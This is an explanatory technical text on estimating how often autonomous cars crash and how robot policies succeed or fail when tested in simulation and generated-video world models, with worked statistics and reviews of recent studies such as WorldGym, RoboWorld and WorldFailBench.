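Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 1,000. Our policy crashes in 2% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 1 in 50,000 trips. If we simulate 10,000 ordinary trips, there is an 82% chance that we see no crash at all. Instead, we put a dangerous cut-in into half of them:

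| Situation | Share of real trips (p) | Share of rollouts (q) | Weight (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-in | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Any other trip | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

We should now see about 100 crashes in the 5,000 rollouts with cut-ins. Each counts as 0.002 of a crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 50,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million rollouts to be as precise, so we've reduced the number of rollouts by a factor of 500.

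The method can go wrong if the engineers misjudge where the danger is. Suppose just one of the 5,000 other trips ends in a crash, perhaps because low sun blinded a camera. That crash has a weight of 1.998, almost ten times the combined weight of the 100 cut-in crashes, and it multiplies the estimate by about eleven. The engineers would then need many more rollouts with low sun to find the true rate. If the sample had contained no such crash, they would have reported a precise figure that was much too low.

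Estimates also become unreliable in longer scenarios, because the weight for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for each decision the simulated driver makes. If each of 20 moves is made twice as likely as in real traffic, the rollout's weight is about one in a million. A few rollouts with much larger weights then dominate the total.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They built simulated traffic from recordings of ordinary driving and trained some of the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in, at moments when a crash was possible. At all other moments these cars drove normally, so the ratio p/q was 1 and only the few critical decisions changed the weight.

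Training such cars is difficult because most moments of driving have nothing to do with a crash, so a network that learns from all of them gets very little information from each. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense".

Feng and colleagues then tested a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one. The surrounding traffic was simulated, so collisions with it did no damage. They report that their method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal simulated traffic. A 1,000-fold speedup would reduce a requirement of 275 million miles to 275,000.

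The large number of decisions in traffic had been a serious obstacle to importance sampling, and the study showed that engineers can overcome it. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting estimate as unbiased, meaning right on average, but this applies to the model of normal traffic that they built from recordings. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cut-ins will be half the true rate, however many rollouts the engineers run. Using a physical car removed some modeling errors, such as those in its brakes and steering, but not errors in how other people drive.

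### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Many simulated driving tests only look for failures. If a search produces 40 crashes in 1,000 rollouts, engineers can examine each one and fix the faults without knowing how often they would cause crashes in real driving. But 4% is not the crash rate in real driving, because the search chose dangerous situations. To estimate that rate, the engineers need a defensible figure for how often each situation occurs.

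Generated scenarios often come without an estimate of how often they would occur in real driving. Xiaomi's team chose the road, weather, traffic and hazards for its synthetic videos independently of one another. That gives good variety for training, but real conditions are correlated. Ice and heavy snow, for example, occur on the same day much more often than independent draws would suggest, so the share of crashes in a set built this way would not predict the share on any real road.

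For a very rare hazard, an engineer may need only an upper limit on how often it occurs, not the exact frequency. If a car meets an elephant at most once in a billion miles, elephants can't cause more than one crash per billion miles, even if the car hits every one. This argument doesn't work for a hazard that nobody has listed, or for a thousand different hazards that are each this rare.

Critics of scenario testing argue that no generator samples situations its makers neither thought of nor recorded. In importance sampling, a situation with zero probability under the sampling distribution q never appears, so no weight can correct for its absence. The simulated crash rate then leaves out that danger, and the omission can't be detected from the results.

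Waymo answers that older simulators learned only from a company's own drives, whereas Genie 3 trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so Waymo's model can produce situations that no Waymo car has met. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would detect. This partly meets the objection, because many people have filmed floods that no robotaxi drove through. But someone still has to request a flood or sample from a process that produces one. The simulated lidar data are also predictions for conditions in which the fleet may have recorded no lidar data, so a realistic picture of floodwater is weak evidence that the car would detect the water's edge.

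Developers can use road records to estimate how often a fleet will meet kinds of hazard that are missing from those records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that estimates the chance that the next event is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 hazards and 50 of them were each the only one of their kind, about 0.5% of the hazards it meets next will be of a new kind. At one hazard every 1,000 miles, that is about one new kind every 200,000 miles. The result depends on how finely hazards are divided into kinds, and it applies only to the roads in the record, but it gives critics and developers something to measure and gives developers a reason to keep driving on real roads.

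### What regulators ask of virtual tests

European and UN rules let manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane, allows simulation particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. The manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

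In 2022, the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. It set out a more detailed credibility assessment for simulations. Manufacturers must document what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces reality, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the intended assessment. They must also compare its results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty.

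Xiaomi's correlations would be relevant under such rules but would not be enough to support a virtual test of, say, a child running out between parked cars. For that, a manufacturer would need to run physical tests of similar situations, probably with a dummy on a track, and compare when the real and simulated cars began to brake and where they stopped.

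## 2024–2026: testing robots inside generated video

Robot arms that tidy tables fail often enough that a few dozen trials will reveal the problem, so their developers worry less about rare events than carmakers do. These robots are hard to simulate because most of them work from camera images. Acharya and colleagues could simulate Pusher with 12 numbers, but a policy that finds a banana by sight needs new images of the table as the arm moves.

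Engineers used to build those pictures by hand. In an important precedent, SIMPLER (2024), Li and colleagues set up scenes in a physics simulator to match the starting conditions of real tests, tuned them, and used them to compare policies trained only on real robot data. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues point out that matching simulated images to real ones can take experts months, and that soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate at all.

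A video model that responds to actions avoids most of this work. Given a photograph and a planned arm movement, it generates the images that the robot's cameras would record next, so a test can start from one photograph per camera. This suits vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. These policies accept almost any instruction, so there is a lot to test. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of OpenVLA, one such policy, for which 2,500 real runs took 100 hours of human work.

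### From photograph to verdict

A test inside generated video works as follows:

1. Engineers supply a starting image from each camera and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
2. The policy outputs its next movements, often about a second's worth.
3. The video model generates the images that would follow.
4. The policy receives those images and outputs more movements, and the loop continues until time runs out.
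5. A person, or a vision-language model that can answer questions about images, watches the video and decides whether the robot did the task.

Errors can enter at every stage. A photograph doesn't show how heavy a bottle is or whether a drawer sticks, so the model has to predict without that information, as it did with the hidden arm strength in Pusher.

The model may also follow the movements too loosely. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested this with blocks moving on a grid. When they encoded the blocks' velocities as text for a language model, the video was accurate for one block but soon lost precision with three. Feeding in the raw numbers instead worked much better.

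Many policies also take the positions of the arm's joints as input. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates these positions by adding up the velocities that the policy commands. The calculated positions keep changing even when the edge of the table would have stopped a real arm.

The generated images can also contain errors. Choromanski and colleagues show a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. In a closed loop, the policy may reach for the new object, and the rest of the run tests its response to an impossible event.

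### The automated judge

A judge makes mistakes even when the video is perfect. If it recognises a share a of the real successes and wrongly passes a share b of the failures, a policy with a true success rate s will appear to have a rate of

a × s + b × (1 − s).

If a is 90% and b is 5%, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 22%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 73%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 60 points to 51. As with model error, running more rollouts doesn't correct this. The order can also change if the judge marks one policy's failures as successes more often than another's, for example because the first policy tends to leave the banana balanced on the rim of the bowl.

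Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and found that it rarely marked a failed run as a success, which matters most for avoiding overestimates. But judges usually receive only a sample of the frames. Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4o one frame per second from each half of a 30-second run and kept the higher of the two scores, skipping the second half if GPT-4o found a success in the first. A robot that put the banana in the bowl and then knocked the bowl off the table could still receive the full score.

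Ma and colleagues trained a judge to compare generated runs with real ones on a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or 3 means that the generated run ended the same way as the real one, and 0 or 1 means that it didn't. On more than 5,000 videos, the judge gave the same score as people 88% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time. The 99% figure may count some disagreements about whether the runs ended the same way, since scores of 1 and 2 are only one point apart.

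### Measuring agreement with real trials

Studies of video models usually test several policies in both worlds and compare the two lists of success rates. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the points follow a straight line. If policy i has a real success rate xᵢ and a simulated rate yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

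The Pearson correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 20%, 40% and 60% and simulated rates of 50%, 60% and 70%. The differences from the averages are −20, 0 and 20 points for the real rates and −10, 0 and 10 for the simulated ones, so r = 400 / √(800 × 200) = 1. Despite this perfect correlation, the simulation overestimates the policies' success rates by 30, 20 and 10 points, an average of 20. An operator who required a success rate of 65% and relied on the simulation would wrongly accept the third policy, whose real rate is 60%.

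Spearman's rank correlation ignores the rates and compares only the order. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of policies and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's real and simulated ranks. In the example it is also 1.

Rank correlation penalises a swap between two nearly equal policies as much as a swap between two neighbours in the ranking that are far apart in quality. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Choromanski and colleagues take from the SIMPLER study, allows for the difference:

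MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j).

Here v(i, j) is the gap between the real success rates of policies i and j if the simulation ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. We take the largest v(i, j) for each policy i, then average these values over all policies. A lower average is better.

If the simulated rates in the example were 50%, 70% and 60%, the two better policies would be ranked in the wrong order. Their real rates are 20 points apart, so the MMRV would be (0 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.13. If their real rates were 40% and 41%, the same mistake would give an MMRV of only 0.007. The smaller value makes sense for someone choosing a policy, since the wrong choice would lower the real rate by only one percentage point.

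### WorldGym

Quevedo and colleagues' method later became known as WorldGym. They trained a single video model on recordings from nine kinds of robot and on runs in LIBERO, the conventional simulator that PrimeSim also used. They argue that all tasks and policies share one physical world, so recordings of one task can help a single model predict another.

The researchers first ran an open-loop test of the generated video. They replayed actions from real recordings that the model had not seen in training and compared the generated videos with the real ones. The generated arms followed the real movements closely, but realistic contact with objects was harder to generate.

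The researchers compared policies by running them in closed loop with the model and checking the success rates against those in LIBERO rather than on a real robot. The model ranked the policies correctly, but it underestimated success for the kind of actions it had trained on and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones.

This pattern can mislead a developer deciding whether to replace an old policy, because the old policy's runs are often in the training data. Suppose the old policy really succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 50%. An evaluation that underestimates the old policy by only 6 points and overestimates the new one by 6 would put them at 54% and 56%, and the developer would switch to the worse policy.

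### Gemini Robotics policies in familiar scenes

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published a much larger test against real robots. Choromanski and colleagues started with Veo 2, a general-purpose video generator, and trained it further on robot recordings. Their robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras. The model generates all four camera views as tiles of one picture, which helps keep them consistent.

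The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, which included putting grapes in a compartment of a box and a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the position of the objects, the clutter around them and the background. They also reworded the instructions, added typing errors and translated some into other languages. They matched each of the resulting 80 combinations of scene and instruction with a real test. Every simulated run lasted 8 seconds, and people judged the videos. The study used more than 1,600 real trials across familiar and altered scenes.

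In familiar scenes, the simulation ranked the eight policies accurately. Simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation, but the simulated rates were too low. Underestimating success is safer than overestimating it, though it could still lead a developer to reject a policy that was good enough.

The real success rates are also uncertain, with a standard error of up to 5.6 percentage points if each policy tried each of the 80 combinations once. Repeating the real trials could easily reverse the order of policies a few points apart, so no simulation could be expected to rank them reliably.

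The result also applies only to short tasks, because each run lasts eight seconds. That is long enough to pick up a bar and put it in a bag, but not to unpack a dishwasher. Choromanski and colleagues describe generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more as a future milestone.

### Editing the starting image

Engineers can create a new situation by editing the picture that each test starts from. Choromanski and colleagues described a change in words, such as adding a pink kitchen brush, and an image generator edited the overhead photograph accordingly. A version of Veo then filled in the other three camera views. The researchers also changed the instruction, so the robot had to put the brush, rather than the banana, in the bowl.

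They made four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches in size, as a distraction
- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches in size, as a distraction
- a new object for the robot to pick up, such as a teacup, a toy jeep or the brush

The policies' training data did not include the toys and new objects. These were probably less novel to the video model, Veo, which was trained on a large collection of general video before it was trained on robot footage. But a model can learn more from video about how a teacup looks than about how easily it slips out of a gripper.

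The researchers then recreated the edited scenes with real objects and tested five of the policies. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulation predicted that distractions would do the least harm, changed backgrounds more, and new objects the most. Real trials broadly confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would reach that correlation by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The simulated success rates were again lower than the real ones.

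When Choromanski and colleagues compared the five policies within each condition, agreement was strong for backgrounds and distractions. It was weaker for new objects, where all five policies did badly and differed little, so the evidence for the method is thinnest there. In the videos, an arm told to pick up an unfamiliar object often went for a familiar one, such as the banana, which may explain why the policies failed.

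The same editing can create scenes that would be dangerous to stage. In one generated video, the researchers told the robot to grab a block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. Like searches for simulated car crashes, this method is good for finding faults but doesn't estimate how often they would occur in use.

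### Which design choices matter

Ma and colleagues studied what makes a video model useful for testing policies. They compared seven models using 2,989 paired recordings from eight tasks, and analysed entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. The 324,000 rollouts they report are short segments. A complete run contains 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 full runs.

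The way the model receives actions made a large difference. The researchers scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path, with higher scores being better:

| How the model received actions | Path accuracy |
|---|---|
| No action input | 0.158 |
| Action data through an attention layer | 0.162 |
| Action maps through a separate control network | 0.257 |
| Action maps joined directly to the image data | 0.353 |

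An action map is a picture of where the gripper should be, drawn from the camera's viewpoint, so the model receives the planned position in the same form as the image it has to generate. Sending actions through the attention layer worked only slightly better than giving the model no actions at all.

Adding a memory of earlier frames, including a permanent copy of the first one, also made videos of up to 40 seconds much closer to the real recordings and reduced sudden background changes. The kind of training mattered more than model size. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on robot and driving videos scored better than a general model with 22 billion.

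The advice on training data is less well supported. Adding general videos of physical events to robot recordings gave the best average over seven measures of video quality, but the gain depended on a measure of how steady the pixels look. Without that measure, adding the general videos slightly lowers the average, from 0.619 to 0.612. The same study found that models that predict outcomes worse tend to score higher on steadiness, and even a frozen video looks perfectly steady.

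Ma and colleagues built a model from these lessons, and its reported 14.9% improvement calls for similar caution. The figure is based on an average of six video measures and does not show how closely the model's success rates match real ones. They also compared success rates on four tasks, where their model's results were closer to the real ones than those of three competition entries, which often overestimated success.

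### RoboWorld and the RoboArena leaderboard

RoboArena is a public leaderboard that ranks robot policies using real robot tests. Jeon and colleagues took the starting images from those tests and ran eight of the policies inside their own video model, RoboWorld. RoboWorld had been trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from the same type of robot, but the test environments were outside its training data.

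To limit the build-up of errors, the model was trained to predict from its own slightly imperfect frames as well as real ones. Training on generated frames alone weakens the link between actions and results, because an action recorded in a real scene may not suit a generated one. Mixing in real frames preserves that link.

The comparison took 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each and about 100 hours of computing on one H100, a high-end processor for AI. At about 86 seconds of computing per rollout, the simulation was slower than a real robot would be. Its advantages are that it needs no physical robot, nobody has to reset the table, and it can run on many processors at once.

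RoboWorld's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The judge marked each run from 0 to 5. Unlike a success rate, this scale gave partial credit for progress, so that a policy wouldn't lose all its points when the video model made an object disappear. For example, a run could earn 4 if the video broke down after the robot had started to handle the object.

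This is a reasonable way to avoid penalizing the policy for the model's mistakes, but a score of 4 doesn't mean the robot would have finished the job. With plain success rates, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.944 for the scores and 0.876 for the success rates.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like places where real testing would be difficult, including a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and the inside of a spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, so the simulated ranking hardly changed with the scenery. But nobody tested the policies in real places of this kind. If the real ranking changed there, the stability of the simulated ranking would be a fault. In an orbiting spacecraft, for example, a policy that relies on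 objects staying where it drops them might go from best to worst.

### HF-WM and the problem with replay

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report similarly close agreement for a model called HF-WM. Because robot recordings mostly show successes, the researchers altered the actions from successful runs, for example by changing when the gripper closed. They then rewarded the model for generating videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible.

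They tested six policies from RoboArena, each on the same 90 sessions, with GPT-5 as the judge. The simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. If the real rates come from those 90 sessions, 0.002 is about the smallest possible MMRV above zero. It could arise if the simulation scored two policies equally when their real results differed by one success.

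However, Tu and colleagues probably ran an open-loop test, replaying actions recorded in the real sessions. They write that for each session the model received the first image and "the corresponding policy action sequence". If the policy had been choosing its actions from the generated images, the complete sequence would not have existed at the start.

Recorded actions contain clues about their outcomes. If a real gripper reaches for a cup and misses, the recording shows the arm going back for another try instead of carrying on to the shelf. These later movements strongly indicate whether the grasp succeeded, so a video model that follows them doesn't have to predict the result from the grasp itself. In a closed loop, the model has to predict the result first, and the policy then responds to that prediction even if it is wrong.

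HF-WM's result is good evidence that the model can reproduce real sessions, including failed ones. It is much weaker evidence about a policy that has never run on a real robot, because such a policy has no recorded actions to replay.

### What six or eight policies can establish

The main results look like this side by side:

| Study | Policies | Test | Judge | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
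| Choromanski and colleagues, familiar scenes | 8 | Closed loop | People | Strong correlation, but simulated rates too low |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Closed loop | GPT-4o | Pearson 0.989, rank correlation 0.970 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Probably open loop | GPT-5 | Pearson 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |

Correlations this high are very unlikely to be luck. If we treat the policies as a random sample, a correlation of 0.983 over six policies is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.85 to 0.998, and 0.989 over eight policies is compatible with one from about 0.94 to 0.998. The range for RoboWorld's plain success rates is much wider, from about 0.54 to 0.98.

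But developers don't choose policies at random, and the choice strongly affects the result. A correlation is easy to raise by including some very good policies and some very bad ones. Suppose a simulation gave these results:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 10% |
| C | 15% | 5% |
| D | 75% | 85% |
| E | 80% | 80% |
| F | 85% | 75% |

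The Pearson correlation is 0.97, even though the simulation reverses the order of A, B and C and the order of D, E and F. It separates good policies from bad ones, but developers usually have to choose between two good ones, and there it favors the worse one. The rank correlation is only 0.54 and the MMRV is 0.083, so it helps to report all three measures. The published rank correlation for RoboWorld and MMRV for HF-WM rule out anything this extreme, but a set of six or eight policies still includes only a few close pairs.

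Averaging over tasks also hides errors, because overestimates on some tasks can cancel out underestimates on others. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, repeated the WorldGym procedure with three policies on 17 tasks and compared simulated and real success rates across both policies and tasks. The five video models they tested had Pearson correlations of only 0.49 to 0.62. Different models and policies may explain some of the gap from 0.98. Success rates for single tasks are also based on fewer trials than averages are, so chance alone lowers the correlation. But someone who wants a robot to load a dishwasher still needs a forecast for that task.

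Scardecchia and Yang's test also shows that making simulation faster can weaken the correlation. Their models generate an image by removing noise in several steps, and the figures above used ten. With two steps, the correlation for three of the five models fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. The other two, whose compressed images the researchers had trained to be easier to predict from one moment to the next, kept correlations of 0.51 and 0.67.

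### Using a ranking when the rates are wrong

A ranking can be useful even if every success rate behind it is wrong. Suppose a team saves 20 versions of a policy during training but has enough robot time to test only three. If the simulation underestimates all 20 success rates by about the same amount, it will still identify strong candidates, and the team can choose between them with real tests. The team can also use the simulation to check whether an update has made the policy worse, or to decide what data to collect next. In the Veo study, the simulation correctly identified new objects as the policy's biggest weakness before anyone tested the robot with those objects in the real world.

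This works only if the video model's errors affect all the candidates similarly. Versions from one training run probably meet this condition because they tend to move in similar ways. A policy from another laboratory might grip objects at angles that are rare in the recordings, and WorldGym's errors suggest that the policy's score could then be too high.

An operator can't decide from a ranking whether to deploy the robot in a kitchen, because the best of 20 versions may drop one cup in ten or one in a thousand.

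## 2026: whether simulated failures match real failures

A simulation can match a robot's real success rate and still mislead, because the simulated failures may have different causes or occur under different conditions. Suppose a robot that puts clothes in a basket succeeds in 60 of 100 real runs and 60 of 100 simulated ones. If it dropped the cloth in the real failures but tried to pick up the basket in the simulated ones, its developers would work on how it interprets instructions when they should be improving its grip. If the real failures all happened when the basket was far away, but the simulated ones occurred equally often at every distance, an operator who put the basket at the far end of the room would get much worse results than forecast.

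*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models reproduce why a policy fails, at what stage it fails and what conditions trigger the failure.

### Matched runs in three environments

The researchers collected reference runs in two conventional simulators and on one physical robot:

| Reference environment | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|
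| LIBERO (simulated single arm) | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
| RoboTwin (simulated pair of arms) | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| G1 (physical humanoid robot) | 2 | 4 | 400 |

They then ran the same policies in closed loop inside seven world models, one of which they could use only for RoboTwin. Each simulated run had the same instruction, starting image and initial robot state as a reference run. The researchers had already fine-tuned every model on expert recordings from the environment being simulated, so the training data included the robots used in the test.

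Two vision-language models judged the outcomes of the generated videos and the G1 runs, and a person settled their disagreements. For the reference runs in LIBERO and RoboTwin, the simulator's checks determined success. Two experts then labelled the type and stage of each failure. They agreed on 92% of labels, and a third person decided the rest.

A policy can fail differently on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore ran the policies again from the same starting points in LIBERO and RoboTwin and compared the two sets of reference runs. The differences show roughly how well a perfect world model could score.

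### Why the robot failed, and at which stage

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two types of failure. In a planning failure, the robot pursues the wrong target or does things in the wrong order, such as trying to put soap in a drawer it hasn't opened. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step but doesn't complete it, for example because it closes its gripper beside a mug.

The type frequency error is the gap between the real and simulated shares of all runs that end in each type of failure, averaged over the two types. Suppose 10% of real runs end in planning failures and 30% in execution failures, while the simulated shares are 30% and 10%. The success rate is 60% in both cases, but the type frequency error is 20 percentage points.

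On RoboTwin, the seven models had average errors of 15.9 to 33.5 points, compared with 6.1 points for the repeated reference runs. On LIBERO, the errors ranged from 27.1 to 38.1 points, compared with 4.5. But this measure also depends on how accurately the models predict the robot's overall failure rate. If a policy always succeeds in reality but fails in 40% of simulated runs, the error is 20 points regardless of which types of failure were simulated.

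The researchers divided each task into steps such as reaching, grasping, moving and placing, and labelled each failure with the earliest step at which something decisive went wrong. The stage frequency error is the absolute difference between the shares of runs that fail at each step in reality and in simulation, added up over all the steps, and ranges from 0 to 2. If the only failures are 30% of runs at grasping in reality and 30% at placing in simulation, the error is 0.6. On RoboTwin, the models' errors ranged from 0.633 to 0.817, compared with 0.094 for the repeated reference runs.

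One task was to arrange three blocks by size. With the FastWAM policy, 66% of reference runs failed when the robot tried to grasp the small block, and 16% failed at placing. In the world model DreamDojo, the shares were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would try to improve how the robot places blocks, although the robot's main problem is grasping the small one.

DreamDojo may have made the small block much too easy to grasp, and this single error might explain most of the difference. In the reference environment, only about 32% of runs got past grasping the small block, and half of those failed at placing. In DreamDojo, about 82% got past it, so far more runs could fail at placing, and a little over half of them did. The similar failure rates suggest that DreamDojo may have simulated placing fairly well. Another model, BWM, matched the 66% figure exactly for this policy.

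The researchers also measured how well the models captured differences between policies. For each stage, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the policies' reference and simulated failure frequencies, then averaged across stages. They did the same for failure types. DW05, the model that best tracked success rates on RoboTwin, had a correlation of 0.597 for success, only 0.052 for stages and 0.402 for failure types. Repeated reference runs had correlations of 0.942, 0.903 and 0.814 respectively, so chance explains little of the shortfall.

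Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement on outcomes does not guarantee agreement on failures. DW05's results support this, but it is the only one of the seven that agreed even moderately well on outcomes. The others had success correlations between −0.307 and 0.260, so their poor results on stages are unsurprising. The study doesn't establish whether a model with a success correlation of 0.95 would also get the stages wrong.

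### Finding the conditions that cause failure

A failure boundary is a point where a small change in the scene makes a reliable policy unreliable. The researchers looked for these boundaries by moving, turning or resizing one object in small steps and running the policy ten times at each step. In each simulator, they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

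Choosing the pairs with the largest changes favours those in which luck exaggerated the difference, and luck can strongly affect a success rate measured over ten runs. The researchers therefore kept the same pairs and measured the success rates again with ten new runs per condition. They also ran each world model ten times per condition.

Order accuracy is the share of pairs for which the simulated success rate changes in the same direction as the reference rate, with no change counted as wrong. The gap error measures how far off the size of the change is:

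gap error = (1/n) × Σ |(R₁ − R₂) − (W₁ − W₂)|.

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reference success rates under the two conditions in a pair, W₁ and W₂ are the world model's rates, and n is the number of pairs.

Suppose the clothes robot's reference success rate falls from 90% to 30% when someone moves the basket, while the simulated rate falls from 90% to 80%. The real change is 60 points and the simulated change is 10, so the gap error for this pair is 50 points. Order accuracy still counts the pair as correct, because both rates fall.

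A deployer who saw the reference results would mark the floor so that the basket stays in its first position, or wait until the robot can handle both. Given the simulated results instead, they would probably let staff put the basket wherever they liked. If the basket then spent half its time in each position, the robot would succeed in 60% of runs instead of the expected 85%. With only ten rollouts per position, the deployer might not notice the simulated drop, because the difference between nine successes and eight is well within sampling error.

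In 420 RoboTwin comparisons covering seven world models and 60 pairs, the models understated the size of the change 400 times (95.2%). The best order accuracy was 68.5% for changes in position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, and no model was best at all three. Repeated reference runs scored between 95% and 100%.

In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's reference success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase and one predicted no change. The other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

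The researchers ran the models only at conditions where the reference rate changed sharply, so the 95.2% figure doesn't mean that world models understate the effect of every change. If a simulated policy begins to fail when the basket has moved 14 centimetres instead of 10, the model's failure boundary is slightly misplaced, but the test records no change. The test also included no pairs chosen because the reference rate stayed the same, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

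### Results on the physical robot

The G1 humanoid had two tasks, sweeping rubbish into a dustpan and putting clothes in a basket. Its four policy versions succeeded in 28% to 65% of sweeping runs and 28% to 78% of clothes runs. The evaluation included six world models.

In the G1 runs, average type frequency errors ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points, lower than on RoboTwin. The two best models, GE-Sim 2.0 and A2World, were both below 10 points. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat these runs, so nobody knows how much of the error is due to chance, but chance accounted for about 6 points on RoboTwin. GE-Sim 2.0 and A2World may therefore have reproduced the balance of planning and execution failures quite well. Stage frequency errors were still large, ranging from 0.337 to 0.834.

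The models were less consistent at capturing differences between policy versions. A2World had the highest correlations for sweeping, at 0.51 for failure types and 0.47 for stages, but its correlations for clothes were only −0.21 and 0.05. With only four versions per task, correlations like these could easily arise by chance.

The researchers ran the boundary test only against LIBERO and RoboTwin, so it provides no direct evidence about how well world models predict the effect of moving a real basket. Repeating the test on the G1 with 60 pairs and ten runs per condition could take 1,200 runs, three times as many as the whole G1 study, and finding the pairs would take more. An operator worried about one change needs far fewer. Ten real runs with the basket in each position would usually reveal a drop in success rate from 90% to 30%, because 60 points is more than three times the standard error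 of the difference.

### Why simulated actions succeed too easily

A common error in generated video is that a cup rises even though the gripper closed beside it. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's tendency to show success after an action that should fail "optimism bias". It measures this bias by altering successful actions so that they should fail, then recording how often the model still shows success. The six alterations include a weak grip, an early release and a tilted wrist.

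They evaluated 12 model configurations and reported that the bias is widespread. They also found that how realistic a video looked was a poor guide to whether the model followed the robot's actions, and that larger models did not reliably follow those actions better. The size of the bias is less clear. In a pilot study of four models, the table gives rates from 15.0% to 50.0%, but the text gives 62.1% for a model the table lists at 35.7%.

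Yang and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because robot recordings contain so few failures. If almost every recording of a cup on a table ends with the cup in the gripper, a model can predict most recordings well without learning how the exact position of the gripper affects the result. They describe the model's prediction as a product of two parts:

p(video | start, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | start) × p_residual(video | start, actions).

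The first part is what usually happens from this starting point, and the second is the effect of these actions. Suppose the first part makes success 19 times as likely as failure. The gripper then misses the cup by 2 centimetres, but the model was trained on few misses, so the second part makes failure only 5 times as likely as success. The combined odds are still 19 to 5 in favour of success, so the cup rises in 79% of rollouts.

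This could also explain why the models understated the effects of scene changes. If the simulated outcome depends mostly on what usually happens, moving the basket will barely change it.

The evidence that missing failures cause the bias is suggestive but incomplete. Tu and colleagues built HF-WM, a model that closely matched real success rates when it replayed recorded actions. They also compared six other models on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. They used a separate network to recover the robot's actions from each generated video, then measured how far these were from the actual commands. All six models did worse on the failed runs. The error rose from 0.445 to 0.712 for OSCAR, but only from 1.101 to 1.114 for Cosmos 3. The successful runs came from the DROID collection, and the researchers say the failed ones were collected separately, so differences in rooms, cameras or tasks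 may explain some of the gap.

WorldFailBench's results on LIBERO complicate the explanation, because its models had also trained on expert recordings, yet some predicted far too many failures. In a task that involved putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, DreamDojo showed the robot failing to grasp the soup in 98% to 100% of runs, depending on the policy, while the reference figures were 18% to 36%. In another task, turning a book by 10 degrees reduced the reference success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% success both before and after.

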